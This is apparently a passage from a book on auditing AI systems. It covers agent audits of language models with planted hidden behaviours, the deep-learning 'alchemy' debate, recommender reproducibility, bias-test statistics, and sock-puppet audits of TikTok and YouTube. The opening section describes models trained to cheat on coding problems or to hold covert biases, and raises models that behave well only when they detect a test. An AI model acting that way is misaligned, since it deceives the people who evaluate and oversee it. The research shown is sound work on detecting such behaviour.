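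With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The most helpful tool gave the model many varied pieces of raw text to continue, outside the chat format, and raised the rate to 58.0 per cent. Two similar tools reached 53.2 and 51.6 per cent. One made the model write the user's next message, and the other supplied the opening words of its answer. Tools that used the model's internal values did worse than these three, and sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall. On the models that were hardest to audit, no tool improved on chat alone by more than about two percentage points.

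Sheshadri and colleagues classify the successful tools as black-box, but an auditor could not use them through an ordinary chat window. An operator who offers "black-box access" might mean only a chat window, so the auditor should also ask for control of the raw input.

Sparse autoencoders did help with some behaviours. One model was selectively sceptical of AI regulation. The agent found this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with an autoencoder, which revealed features related to regulation and criticism of government. With two of the successful black-box tools, the agent found it in 15 of 16 runs. Another model wrote programs that cheated on impossible problems. The autoencoder pointed to competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding.

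These results depend heavily on how the researchers planted the behaviour. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes audits of 163 clinical language models with planted biases. Black-box audits succeeded much more often on models that tended to state their bias openly (correlation 0.79). A planted behaviour can also leave unusual traces inside a model that make it easier to find than a fault that arose in ordinary training.

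In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by studying behaviour that nobody had planted. For example, the language model Gemma misdescribed the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. When they renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake only once in 30, so the names had misled it. They collected many such experiments and asked another AI agent to predict, from the original conversation and a proposed edit, whether the edit would change the behaviour. Three tools for reading internal values, including sparse autoencoders, did not improve the agent's predictions.

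The tools' output usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. For the tool that describes internal values in plain language, the output explicitly stated that one caused the other in only 0.6 per cent of the true cases. Karvonen and colleagues did not let the agent edit the input, since that would have given it the answer. An auditor can edit the input, so the result matters most for questions she can't settle that way, such as whether a model behaved well only because it had detected a test.

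The models in these games produce text, but Liu and Yang ran a similar test on models closer to those that score loans and benefit claims. They made three flawed copies of each of their eight stroke models, for instance by reversing the effect of a risk factor or by predicting too little risk for one group of patients. OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra then audited all 32 models three times each, and could only submit patient data and see the predictions. It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs and nearly always listed it first. The three failures were all on the copy with the smallest reversal. When the researchers gave it the weights of the two unaltered neural networks, it described them hardly more accurately than it had from queries.

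However, the prompt named the kinds of problem to look for, and a program the researchers had written to find these kinds found all 24 flaws. GPT-6 Astra also reported many other problems, on average 17 for each unaltered model. Of the reports the researchers could check, 60 per cent failed a test fixed in advance, mostly because the effect was real but small, and 15 per cent described something the researchers could not find in the model. The patterns GPT-6 Astra found were not reliable guides to medicine either. Of the 601 unexpected relationships it listed in the unaltered models, only 11 per cent held among the later patients, compared with 6 per cent for pairs of features chosen at random.

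## The alchemy critique of deep learning, the replies and the evidence

The fourth premise of the argument for readable models is that the makers of deep networks cannot supply the understanding that auditors lack. Amodei's recent essay supports this premise, but the best-known support dates from December 2017, when two machine learning researchers told their colleagues that the field had become alchemy. If they were right, an operator's engineers may not be able to tell an auditor much about why their system behaves as it does. But their complaint was narrower than the word "alchemy" suggests, and researchers have since tested parts of it.

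### The 2017 talk

Ali Rahimi, then at Google, gave the talk at the conference now called NeurIPS. He and Ben Recht, of the University of California, Berkeley, had just won its "test of time" award for a paper of 2007. The method in that paper computes

z = v₁cos(r₁·x + c₁) + v₂cos(r₂·x + c₂) + …

A computer picks the numbers r and c at random and never changes them. Training sets only the weights v, so the result is a linear model whose features are random mixtures of the real ones. Rahimi and Recht proved that with enough random features the method comes close to an older one that mathematicians understood well. In the talk, Rahimi recalled that people at the conference used to insist on such arguments, and he complained that the field no longer did.

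Synced's *LeCun vs Rahimi* reports that Rahimi credited alchemists with discovering metallurgy, glass-making and various medicines, so he was not claiming that deep learning fails. But alchemists also believed they could turn base metals into gold, and scientists later had to throw out most of their theories. Rahimi thought alchemy was acceptable for a photo-sharing service. But engineers were now also building systems that govern health care and civil debate, and he wanted those "built on top of verifiable, rigorous, thorough knowledge, and not on alchemy". These uses can be hard to separate, because the ranking on a photo-sharing service can also influence civil debate.

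Rahimi's first example was *gradient descent*, the procedure that engineers use to train almost all deep networks. The computer works out how a slight change in each weight would affect the error, then moves every weight a small step in the direction that reduces it. The *learning rate*, η, sets the size of the steps. Rahimi ran gradient descent on a two-layer network with no nonlinear step, which only had to learn a linear rule. The error fell quickly, then almost stopped falling well short of the solution. Another algorithm, which also takes account of how the slope of the error changes, solved the same problem, so the network had not reached a dead end.

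A case with two weights shows how gradient descent can stall. Suppose the error is ½(w₁² + 0.0001w₂²), which is smallest when both weights are 0. Each step with learning rate η multiplies w₁ by 1 − η and w₂ by 1 − 0.0001η. If η is above 2, w₁ grows in size at every step. With η = 1, w₁ reaches 0 in one step, but after 10,000 steps w₂ still has 37 per cent of its starting value.

Rahimi also described training that broke for trivial reasons. A colleague had reported that his network's error rate jumped from below 25 per cent to nearly 100 per cent after someone changed how the software TensorFlow rounds numbers. In two other examples, from TensorFlow's public list of reported problems, training reached a very different solution when the computer added up numbers in a different order, which should affect only the last digits of the total.

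The third example was *batch normalisation*, a step that Ioffe and Szegedy at Google had introduced in 2015 and that most deep networks soon included. During training, the computer processes cases in batches. For each unit, it takes the values a across the batch, subtracts their mean μ, divides by their standard deviation σ, and then applies a scale γ and a shift β that it learns along with the weights:

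â = γ(a − μ)/σ + β

Networks with batch normalisation train faster. Ioffe and Szegedy argued that whenever the early layers change, the later layers receive different inputs and have to adapt again. They called this *internal covariate shift* and said that batch normalisation reduces it. Rahimi asked what exactly internal covariate shift was, what evidence showed that batch normalisation reduced it, and why reducing it would speed up training. The explanation was standard, but nobody had good answers to these questions.

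### The addendum and the remedies of 2018

A few days later Rahimi and Recht published *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), which corrects some of the examples. The change in rounding had turned one of the training settings from 0.999 into 1, which made the program divide by zero. This was a software bug, so it was little evidence about gradient descent. The two cases involving the order of addition remained valid. The two-layer example had used a rule with a condition number of 10²⁰, meaning that it stretched some directions 10²⁰ times as much as others. A colleague suspected that the example was unrealistically extreme, but Rahimi and Recht got similar behaviour with 10⁵.

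In the addendum, they also explain that by rigour they meant mainly better experiments, like those physicists use to isolate one cause in a complicated system, and only secondarily more theorems. They objected to experiments done only to beat a benchmark. They did not want people to invent less, and they regretted that Rahimi had left out a sentence saying how well batch normalisation works.

In April 2018 Rahimi and several collaborators presented a paper proposing remedies at a conference in Vancouver. *Has artificial intelligence become alchemy?* (2018), a report in *Science* by the journalist Matthew Hutson, describes some of these remedies. In an *ablation study*, researchers remove the parts of a system one at a time to see what each contributes. Other researchers had done this to a leading translation program and found that it translated better without most of its parts. In *sliced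 analysis*, researchers break the results down by type of case, because an average can hide a loss. Suppose a lender's old system was 80 per cent accurate for every type of customer, and its new network is 82 per cent accurate overall. If the network is 84 per cent accurate for the nine in ten customers with long credit histories, accuracy for the rest has fallen to 64 per cent. The remedies also included sanity checks on data unlike the usual test data, such as data from users with a different demographic mix, and tuning simple methods as carefully as the new method that has to beat them.

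An auditor can also do sliced analysis and sanity checks. The auditor must be able to run the finished model and have a record of the right answers, but doesn't need a theory of why the model learned what it did. An ablation study often requires retraining the model, so usually only the operator can do one.

### The replies

Yann LeCun, who directed AI research at Facebook, answered the next day. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, he called the comparison insulting and, more importantly, wrong. Inventors had built telescopes before anyone had a theory of optics, steam engines before thermodynamics and aeroplanes before aerodynamics. He thought theory came later because theorists prefer simple phenomena and take up a complex one only once it has practical importance. He likened criticising engineers for the missing theory to criticising James Watt for not being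 Carnot, the founder of thermodynamics.

LeCun also thought the critique was dangerous. For more than ten years, most researchers had abandoned neural networks, which often worked well, for methods with proofs, because nothing guaranteed that training a network would succeed. He compared this to a man looking for his lost car keys under a street light although he knows he dropped them somewhere else. His examples of methods with proofs included random features, for which Rahimi and Recht had just received their prize. LeCun wrote that if Rahimi was unhappy with the state of the theory, he should work on it.

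This answers Rahimi's use of the conference's earlier standards as a model, since LeCun gave a concrete example of the harm they had done. But neither the talk nor the addendum proposed giving up methods that lack a theory. LeCun's examples also concern how inventions come about, while Rahimi's worry about health care was about when people should rely on them. Hoogland (2025), in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, uses the steam engine to argue the opposite, that engineers needed a science of steam to prevent disasters. Both versions of the history understate the importance of testing. In 1852 the United States required inspectors to test steamboat boilers by pumping water into them under pressure, which they could do without knowing any thermodynamics.

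Rahimi replied within hours that he was asking for simple experiments and simple theorems. According to Synced, LeCun agreed that both were good, but he raised an objection that applies only to the theorems. He doubted that simple theorems about neural networks would always exist, just as there is no general formula for the motion of three bodies under gravity.

Ferenc Huszár, a machine learning researcher, thought LeCun had partly argued against things Rahimi never said. In *Alchemy, Rigour and Engineering*, he distinguished inventing a method, explaining why an existing method works, and filling an obvious gap between known methods. He argued that the field rewarded explanations too little. He was comfortable with using methods that nobody could yet explain, but not with careless evaluation. A researcher who tries many versions of an idea and reports the best is in effect running many statistical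 tests. If twenty worthless changes each have a 5 per cent chance of looking like an improvement, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will.

Huszár had also found theoretical faults in two published methods, and other researchers told him that the methods worked in practice anyway. He thought it was a problem for a method to work for reasons other than those its inventors gave. An auditor would have the same problem with the pneumonia model, which was right about asthma patients only because those patients received intensive care.

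Boaz Barak, a theoretical computer scientist, agreed with LeCun that someone with a practical goal should not limit herself to methods she can analyse. But in *Looking for car keys under the streetlight*, he argued that someone whose goal is understanding can sensibly start with what she can analyse and work outwards. Rahimi's two-layer network is an example. Nobody would use it for a real task, but its simplicity ruled out other explanations for the stalled training.

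Others have been willing to accept the label. Quanta Magazine's *The Uselessness of Useful Knowledge* (2021) asked whether a new alchemy would be such a bad thing. In 2024 the computer scientist Zico Kolter gave a talk called *Is this really science? A lukewarm defense of alchemy*.

### Testing the explanation of batch normalisation

Within six months of the talk, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues had run the kind of experiment the speaker had asked for, described in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (2018). They trained a standard image-recognition network in three ways: without batch normalisation, with it, and with it plus random noise. They added the noise just after each normalisation step and changed its mean and spread at every step of training, so the inputs to every layer kept shifting. According to the usual explanation, this should have cancelled the benefit of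 batch normalisation.

The noisy network trained almost as well as the one with ordinary batch normalisation, and much better than the plain network, which had no batch normalisation. Yet the noisy network's layers received less stable inputs than the plain network's. Adding the same noise to the plain network stopped it from training at all. Stable inputs therefore can't be why batch normalisation works, at least in this network.

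Santurkar and colleagues also tested the old explanation with a broader definition of shift, since the mean and spread of the inputs may be the wrong things to measure. They computed each layer's gradient, which gives the direction in which the layer should move, before and after updating the layers below it, and took the difference as the amount of shift. Batch normalisation often increased this shift. In a 25-layer network without nonlinear steps, the two gradients were nearly the same without batch normalisation and almost unrelated with it, but the normalised network still learned better.

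Their own explanation is that batch normalisation makes the error change more smoothly as the weights change. The gradient at one point then remains a good guide a little further on, so training can take larger steps. Early in training, the gradient varied nearly a hundred times less along its own direction in the normalised network than in the one without normalisation. They also proved that, under certain conditions, batch normalisation makes the error smoother. Other ways of rescaling the values did not keep the inputs stable, but they helped training about as much and also smoothed the error.

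This is better evidence than the original explanation ever had, but the question is still open. *Batch normalization does not improve initialization* (2025) disputes one of the theoretical results, that batch normalisation gives training a better starting point. *Bug or Feature²* (2026) describes another effect. Functions such as the ReLU never produce negative values, which makes weights drift downwards during training, and batch normalisation happens to suppress this drift because it subtracts the mean. Many newer models use a form of normalisation that does not subtract the mean. *Impact of Batch Normalization on Convolutional Network Representations* (2025) lists other effects researchers have studied, including one on the density of a network's linear regions.

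Some recent textbooks still use internal covariate shift to explain why batch normalisation works. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) introduces the method as the cure for it, and *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes later layers as chasing a moving target. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) treats internal covariate shift and smoothing as complementary explanations and considers smoothing the more directly testable. Rahimi was right that the field had accepted an explanation without evidence and that a simple experiment could test it.

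### Neural recommenders and simple baselines

Hutson distinguishes the alchemy problem from AI's reproducibility problem. Researchers can fail to understand a method that works reliably, as with batch normalisation. They can also be wrong about whether a method works, which was Huszár's concern. The best-documented examples of this error come from recommender systems.

Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019), in *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, found 18 papers from four leading conference series between 2015 and 2018 that proposed a deep learning method for recommending a short list of items. After asking authors for missing material and waiting 30 days, they could reproduce only 7, usually because the code or data for the others was unavailable. They then compared these 7 methods with carefully tuned simple ones.

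One of the simple methods recommends items similar to those a person has already chosen. It measures the similarity of two items as

similarity = (number of people who chose both) / (√(n₁n₂) + h)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people who chose each item. If 100 people watched each of two films and 40 watched both, the similarity is 0.4 when h is 0. If one person watched two obscure films and nobody else watched either, their similarity would be 1. Setting h to 10 lowers the obscure pair's similarity to 0.09 but the popular pair's only to 0.36.

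Simple methods of this kind often beat six of the seven neural methods. The seventh clearly beat them, but did not consistently beat a well-tuned linear model. One paper had compared its network with the item-similarity method but left out h. On one of its datasets, the network's top five suggestions included the item the user actually chose 42 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for recommending the five most popular items to everyone. In a longer version of the study, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research*, Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues (2019) found that simple methods could outperform 11 of 12 reproducible neural methods.

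The problem persisted in 2025. Shehzad, Ferrari Dacrema and Jannach (2025), in *A Worrying Reproducibility Study of Intent-Aware Recommendation Models*, examined 13 recent papers on networks designed to infer what a user wants to do, such as compare products or just browse. They could run the code for five, almost the same proportion as in 2019. For each of the five, at least one traditional method performed consistently better. In one network's published data, the training and test sets overlapped for 17,290 of 23,566 users, so the network was partly tested on answers it had been trained on. After Shehzad and colleagues removed the duplicates, several simple methods outperformed it.

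Researchers now do more of this checking. In *Reproducibility in Recommender Systems*, Said and Bellogín (2026) surveyed the track for such work at the main recommender systems conference and found that it grew from 2 papers in 2020 to 22 in 2025. But these papers mostly rely on the same few datasets and measures as the research they check.

The replications used public datasets and past choices, while Google and the shopping sites tested their rankers on live users and measured gains, so these results do not show that the large platforms' networks are useless. But an operator who justifies an unreadable model by its accuracy should have to show how that accuracy compares with a simple model's. Rudin proposed a similar requirement, and the replications show that the operator also has to put as much effort into tuning the simple model as into tuning its own.

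The simple models are not always easy to read either. Item similarity lets an auditor trace a recommendation to particular things a person has bought. The linear models in these comparisons have a weight for every pair of items, so for the 7.53 million items in the Lazada data, such a model would need about 57 trillion weights. The auditor could look up how much buying a pushchair raises the score of a cot, but could not read through all the weights.

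*SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) shows that picking the best of many results also distorts comparisons between language models. Suppose 100 equally good models each have a 50 per cent chance of solving any task, independently of one another. On a test of 500 tasks, the best of them will typically score about 56 per cent by luck alone. Real models tend to fail on the same tasks, which makes the effect smaller. On a software benchmark with 500 tasks and 173 models, Xu and colleagues estimate that the leaders' score of 79.2 per cent is 0.9 points too high. The record rose 13 times in 2025, and 7 of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points.

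The same thing can happen in an audit. If a lender trains fifty versions of a model and submits the one with the smallest gap between men and women, the gap is probably small partly because of luck. The auditor should measure the gap again on cases the lender did not use to choose the model.

### What theory can now predict

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough recent defence of deep learning theory. It collects results that predict measurements, and prediction is a stricter test of a theory than explanation after the fact.

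The best-known of these are *scaling laws*. As engineers enlarge a network, its average error on new data falls along a simple curve:

error = (k / N)^α

N is the number of weights, and k and α are constants that researchers estimate from smaller networks. Similar curves hold for the amounts of data and computing. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found an α of about 0.076 for language models, so doubling the number of weights cuts the error by about 5 per cent, and a tenfold increase cuts it by about 16 per cent. A company can therefore estimate how well a large model will do before paying to train it. But nobody can yet calculate α reliably from the data and the design, or say for certain why the curve has this shape.

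Theory has also helped with the learning rate. In Hutson's report, François Chollet of Google complained that engineers chose learning rates by folklore. With the usual set-up, the best learning rate falls as a network gets wider, so engineers must search for it again at each size. Yang and colleagues worked out how the starting weights and the learning rates of the different layers should change with width. With their scheme, the best setting stays nearly the same as the network widens, so engineers can find it on a small network and use it on a large one. The proof applies only to infinitely wide networks, and Simon and colleagues acknowledge that it does not fully explain why the method works so well on real ones.

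Researchers also understand better what a learning rate does. In the two-weight example, training became unstable when η was above 2, because the curvature in the first direction was 1. For a curvature of s, the limit on η is 2/s, so training at a given learning rate is stable for curvatures up to 2/η. In 2021 Cohen and colleagues found that when they trained real networks on all the data at once, the largest curvature rose to about 2/η and then stayed close to it. Later work explained why the curvature stops rising there and closely predicted the path of the weights. Researchers still can't explain why it rises in realistic networks, and most engineers use variants of gradient descent that the theory covers less well.

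Simon and colleagues expect a mature theory, but they say that training and using large models "remains more alchemy than science". Their list of open problems includes why some training algorithms work better than others, which is close to Rahimi's original complaint. A sceptic in the discussion of the blog post *The paper that killed deep learning theory* became slightly more positive after reading some of the work Simon and colleagues cite.

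A scaling law predicts a model's average error before the model is built, but it does not predict who will bear the errors, which matters to an auditor. Two credit models could lie on the same curve even if one made most of its mistakes about Finnish speakers.

### Two kinds of ignorance

Rahimi complained that he and other researchers do not know why their training recipes work, whereas Amodei complained that they do not know what a trained model computes when it produces an answer. People easily confuse the two problems. Synced, for instance, described Rahimi's talk as being about the "black box problem". But the addendum mentions interpretability only at the end, as important work that complements what it calls for.

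A person can have either kind of knowledge without the other:

| Model | Why does training work? | What does the trained model compute? |
|---|---|---|
| Short linear model | Understood | Readable |
| Linear model on thousands of random features | Understood | Not readable |
| Two-unit network | Partly understood | Readable |
| Large deep network | Partly understood | Not readable |

Rahimi and Recht's method belongs in the second row. It has the kind of proofs that Rahimi found missing from deep learning, but a loan officer could not explain a refusal using a weight on cos(0.3 × income − 1.2 × debt ratio + 2.1). More rigour about training would not by itself have given the Finnish applicant a reason for the refusal.

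Researchers still debate why batch normalisation helps, but its effect on a finished model is easy to state. When the model is in use, engineers normally replace the batch's mean and standard deviation with fixed averages from training. The formula then only multiplies each value by a constant and adds another, so they can merge it into the neighbouring layer's weights. The long dispute about internal covariate shift therefore does not make the model's decisions harder to trace.

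If an operator forgets to switch to the fixed averages, an applicant's score depends on who else is in the batch. Suppose a unit has a value of 1 for her and 3 for the only other applicant. With γ = 1 and β = 0, normalisation turns her 1 into −1. If the other applicant's value is −1 instead, hers stays at 1. An auditor can detect this mistake by submitting the same application twice, alongside different applicants each time.

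An operator who doesn't know why a method works can promise less about its results. An engineer can calculate the load a bridge will bear from its plans, but nobody can calculate the gap in approval rates between men and women from a network's design, training data and learning rate. In 2016 Zhang, Recht and colleagues showed that standard image-recognition networks could learn random labels for their training pictures, with almost no change to the training method. The same design can learn a real pattern or memorise noise, and its success on the training data does not show which it has done. If a lender argues that its model must be fair because it used a well-tried network and left out gender, the auditor should ask to see the model's results.

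An auditor who doesn't know what a trained model computes can learn less by reading it, so she has to change the inputs and run the model again to answer the inputs question and the individual question.

Neither limit prevents testing. If a feature changes one decision in a hundred, 300 pairs of applications are usually enough to catch it. This calculation assumes that the auditor drew the pairs at random and recorded the decisions correctly, but it assumes nothing about how the model works or why its training succeeded. The makers' ignorance implies that nobody can audit deep networks only if an audit requires reasons, which is the first premise of the argument for readable models. Auditors can compare groups, or run experiments on how a ranking system affects its users, without knowing the reasons for the system's decisions.

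The makers' ignorance limits how far a test result extends. The 300 pairs support a conclusion about applicants like those the auditor sampled. If a recession brings in a different kind of applicant, she has no theory for extending the result to them, so she has to test again. She also has to retest when the lender retrains the model, even on the same data, since Rahimi's examples from TensorFlow suggest that a change in the order of addition alone can produce a different network. With a short linear model, she could compare the new weights with the old ones instead.

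## Testing a system from outside: matched queries, simulated users and donated data

An auditor who can't find out how a system works can still submit cases to it and record the results. She can write the cases herself for a lender's model, but a social media feed needs a user, so she has to run an account or find people who will share what they saw. This makes feeds much harder to test, and small decisions about the accounts can change the conclusion.

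### Matched queries

In a *matched query*, the auditor submits two cases that differ in one attribute and compares the outcomes. Social scientists used this method on people long before anyone used it on software. In a study published in 2004, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered US job advertisements with invented CVs. CVs with names common among white Americans received about 50 per cent more callbacks than those with names common among Black Americans. Cen and Alur point out that a model is easier to test than a hiring department, because the staff would need a lot of time and could hide their preferences during the test.

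A single pair can prove that gender changed one decision. To measure an overall difference, the auditor needs many cases. Suppose a lender approves 20 per cent of men and 16 per cent of women, and the auditor compares random samples of real applicants. She accepts a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm if the rates are in fact equal (the *significance level*), and she wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting the gap if it is real (the *power*). The number she needs in each group is

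n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two approval rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the values from the normal distribution for the chosen significance level and power. This gives 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.134) / 0.0016, or about 1,440 men and 1,440 women. She would need about 200 of each if the rates were 20 and 10 per cent, and about 6,000 of each if they were 20 and 18 per cent.

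An auditor usually needs fewer cases with matched pairs, because the two applicants in each pair differ only in the trait being tested. If changing the applicant's sex from male to female turns an approval into a refusal in 4 per cent of pairs, and never turns a refusal into an approval, about 200 pairs are enough. If the change hurts the applicant in 10 per cent of pairs and helps in 6 per cent, the average gap is still 4 percentage points, but the auditor needs about 780 pairs.

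Matched pairs show whether the recorded gender affects decisions, which is part of the inputs question, but to find a gap that comes from proxies, the auditor has to compare real men and women.

A test may find no significant gap only because its sample was too small. With 300 applicants in each group, the auditor would have about a 25 per cent chance of detecting the gap between 20 and 16 per cent. Cen and Alur observe that if the auditor presumes a system complies until the data prove otherwise, its operator has a reason to hand over as little data as possible. Presuming non-compliance instead means the operator has to supply enough data to show that any gap is within the permitted limit.

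### Ten bias tests on the same ten models

Even with enough cases, the result depends on what the auditor asks the model to do. In *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026), Guey, Bougault and colleagues ran ten tests of gender bias on the same ten language models, including GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2 and Mistral Large. One test swapped men's and women's names in yes-or-no decisions. Others asked the model to choose between two equally qualified job candidates, describe a person in a given occupation, or work out whom a pronoun referred to.

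Eight of the ten tests detected bias. The other two, which ask about stereotypes directly, found almost none because the models nearly always answered "unknown" or "equal". The eight tests disagreed on which models were most biased. Mistral Large, for example, had the strongest male bias in the pronoun test but no overall bias in the hiring test. Agreement among the eight rankings, measured by Kendall's W, was 0.07. Identical rankings would score 1, and random rankings would average about 0.12.

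The direction of the bias differed between tests. When the models had to choose a candidate, they tended to favour women, but their descriptions of people followed male stereotypes. The result was more extreme in a version of the hiring test about social class, where the models chose the working-class candidate in 273 of 278 decisions.

Leading models may be too alike to rank, so Guey and colleagues added six older or smaller ones. Several tests then gave more consistent results between the two halves of their questions, but the tests still did not agree with one another, which suggests that they measure different things. In a version about age, the rankings agreed more than chance would predict, but the agreement was no longer significant after the researchers removed tests that barely distinguished the models.

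The study is limited because the researchers rebuilt the tests themselves, each test had only 12 to 40 questions about gender, and the sample of models was so small that they can rule out strong agreement between the tests but not weak agreement. They also left Claude Sonnet 4 out of the ranking because it refused to choose between candidates, which may have been the right response. Still, a model's top score on one bias test gives a company little reason to expect it to do best on another, so an auditor of a hiring tool should test it on hiring decisions.

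### Why a feed is harder to query

A lender's model bases its decision on an application, but a feed also depends on the user's history, which an outside auditor can't simply type in. Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, describe a feed as an unknown rule whose inputs are signals about the user, such as age or location, and the record of everything the account has seen and done. The posts a feed selects influence what the user does next, which then becomes part of the record. If a user can respond to each post in four ways, there are 4⁵⁰ (about 10³⁰) ways of responding to the first fifty posts.

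The auditor can't easily repeat one of these histories with a different age either, because the supply of posts keeps changing. The usual solution is a *simulated-user audit*, also called a sock-puppet audit, in which programs pose as users and record what the platform shows them.

### A simulated-user audit of TikTok

Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, tested whether TikTok users can get rid of a topic after showing interest in it. They did five runs each for cooking, fitness and sports betting.

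The researchers first created accounts in the TikTok app on simulated Android phones. They reset each phone's advertising ID and the app's data so that traces of earlier experiments would not affect the new accounts. Software registered the accounts with random email addresses, skipped the question about interests and refused access to the phone's contacts, while the researchers solved any captchas by hand. Location and language can also matter. *Empire Amplifier* (2026), an audit of YouTube in Kyrgyzstan, used computers inside the country, set the browser's language to Kyrgyz and used each simulated user only once.

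The next step was to give the accounts a history. One account searched for the topic and watched 25 of the results. It then went through 200 videos in its feed, watching every video on the topic to the end and leaving the others within two seconds. A control account skipped every video.

Kaplan and colleagues then made four copies of the trained account by sending TikTok the same network traffic again, so each had the same history of videos from the feed. They found that the feed treated such copies alike. The copies are equivalent to matched queries because they differ only in what they do next. Over the next 200 videos, two copies skipped everything. The other two watched each video on the topic and then marked it "Not interested". For a final 200 videos, one account from each pair started watching the topic again while the other carried on as before.

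*Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026) first checked whether TikTok had inferred the political leanings of its test accounts. The researchers trained the accounts on videos from partisan channels and examined their feeds for signs of those leanings. They then compared the order in which each account saw comments. Without the check, an auditor who found no difference in comment order would not know whether the platform treated both sides alike or had failed to tell them apart.

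Collecting the data can change the feed. Kaplan and colleagues needed a link to each video, which the app reveals when a user presses "Share". But TikTok might have treated a press as a sign of interest, so they extracted the links from the network traffic instead.

The auditor then has to label thousands of posts, usually with software, and labelling errors tend to make differences between feeds look smaller. Suppose 30 per cent of one feed and 20 per cent of another is political. If the software recognises 80 per cent of political posts but also labels 10 per cent of the others as political, the measured shares will be 31 and 24 per cent, a gap of 7 points instead of 10. Morosini and colleagues found that existing software recognised political posts badly, so they built a labeller from a language model and checked it against 200 posts they had labelled by hand.

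Finally, the auditor compares the accounts. Even identical accounts rarely see the same posts, so she needs to know how much they differ by chance. Chandio, Dar and Nithyanand (2024), in *How Audit Methods Impact Our Understanding of YouTube's Recommendation Systems*, ran identical simulated users from the same place, within seconds of one another. They concluded that a change had an effect only if it made users diverge more than identical ones did.

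On TikTok, skipping videos on a topic or marking them "Not interested" reduced how much of that topic appeared in the feed. Marking them usually worked better, although users can reach that button only through the "Share" menu or by pressing and holding a video. When accounts began watching the topic again, it came to dominate many of their feeds, more often for cooking and fitness than for betting. Kaplan and colleagues learned this without knowing how TikTok's model represents an interest in betting.

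### Scraping and donated data

*Scraping* means using a program to collect what a website displays, such as posts, view counts and lists of followers. A scraper that does not pose as a particular user can collect far more than a simulated user can, but it can't show what the platform selected for anyone. An auditor needs both kinds of data. If a third of a feed is political, she can tell whether ranking raised that share only if she knows what share of the available posts was political. Platforms' terms often forbid scraping. Morosini and colleagues, whose simulated users scraped the posts they were shown, worked with a law clinic and relied on a 2018 US court decision.

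In a *data donation*, real users let researchers record what they see. *Auditing the audits* uses data from Horus, a browser add-on that volunteers installed. Between October 2022 and January 2024, the add-on recorded 16.7 million appearances of posts in the Twitter timelines of 739 active users. They liked about 91,000 of these posts and retweeted about 21,000, so fewer than 1% of appearances led to either reaction.

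Donated data contain real histories, which may have taken years to build up. But people who agree to install a research tool may use Twitter differently from those who don't, and a browser add-on doesn't record what they see in a phone app. The auditor can't change a volunteer's age to test its effect, and two volunteers of different ages will differ in many other ways. She also can't separate the effect of ranking from the effect of people's own choices unless she can assign users to different rankings at random.

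### How the design of an audit changes its result

Some audits had found that YouTube steers people towards popular videos, and others that it steers them towards niche and extreme ones. Chandio and colleagues tested whether the audits' methods explained the disagreement by varying one design choice at a time. Each simulated user watched 32 training videos and a starting video, then followed YouTube's recommendations for ten steps.

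The starting video affected the recommendations more than the training did. For users trained on fringe videos, the recommended videos averaged 4.9 million views after a popular starting video and 1.7 million after a fringe one. With a fringe starting video, changing all 32 training videos from popular to fringe lowered the average by less, from 4.3 million views to 1.8 million.

The number of steps also mattered. Recommendations averaged 13.7 million views at the first step and 6.0 million at the tenth, and the variety of channels fell from the equivalent of about 24 equally common channels to about 9. Auditors with accurate measurements could therefore reach different conclusions, reporting that YouTube favours popular videos if they stopped after one step, or that recommendations drift towards niche ones if they looked only at the tenth.

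Other choices made no significant difference. Simulated users without accounts, whom YouTube could recognise only by browser cookies, got similar recommendations to those with accounts. Watching 10 per cent of a video worked about as well as watching 25 per cent. These shortcuts could save auditors a lot of money, but the evidence for them is limited because each comparison used only eight sets of recommendations. When the researchers compared watching half of each video with watching a quarter, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the effect ran from −3.5 million to +1.5 million views, so a large effect remains possible.

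The shortcuts may also fail on other platforms. Kaplan and colleagues cite earlier work that found watch time to be one of the strongest influences on TikTok's feed. *Model-based Algorithmic Auditing of Social Media AI Algorithms* (Srba, Pecher and colleagues, 2025) lists cost, poor reproducibility and the difficulty of transferring audits between platforms among the method's main weaknesses.

Outsiders can't tell how accurate an audit of a real platform is, because they don't know the right answer. *Auditing the audits* therefore uses a simulated platform. It trained models on the donated data to predict likes and retweets, then generated 15 days of timelines for 6,363 real accounts interested in French politics. One version put the posts with the highest predicted engagement first, and the other put the newest first. This made it possible to work out what audits with different kinds of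 accounts would have found. The table shows the median age of the posts.

| Simulated accounts | Newest first | Highest engagement first |
|---|---|---|
| Follow 10 to 100 others | 2 h 46 min | 4 h 47 min |
| Follow a realistic number of others | 47 min | 4 h 31 min |
| Read 10 posts per session | 25 min | 4 h 29 min |
| Read 50 posts per session | 1 h 7 min | 4 h 31 min |

An auditor using accounts that follow few others would conclude that engagement ranking makes the typical post 1.7 times as old. With realistic accounts, she would find that the typical post is almost six times as old. This is a practical problem because three quarters of Twitter users follow more than 150 accounts, while the simulated users in one 2020 audit followed between 55 and 59. Longer sessions instead lower the ratio, from about 11 with 10 posts per session to about 4 with 50. The volunteers read a median of 30.

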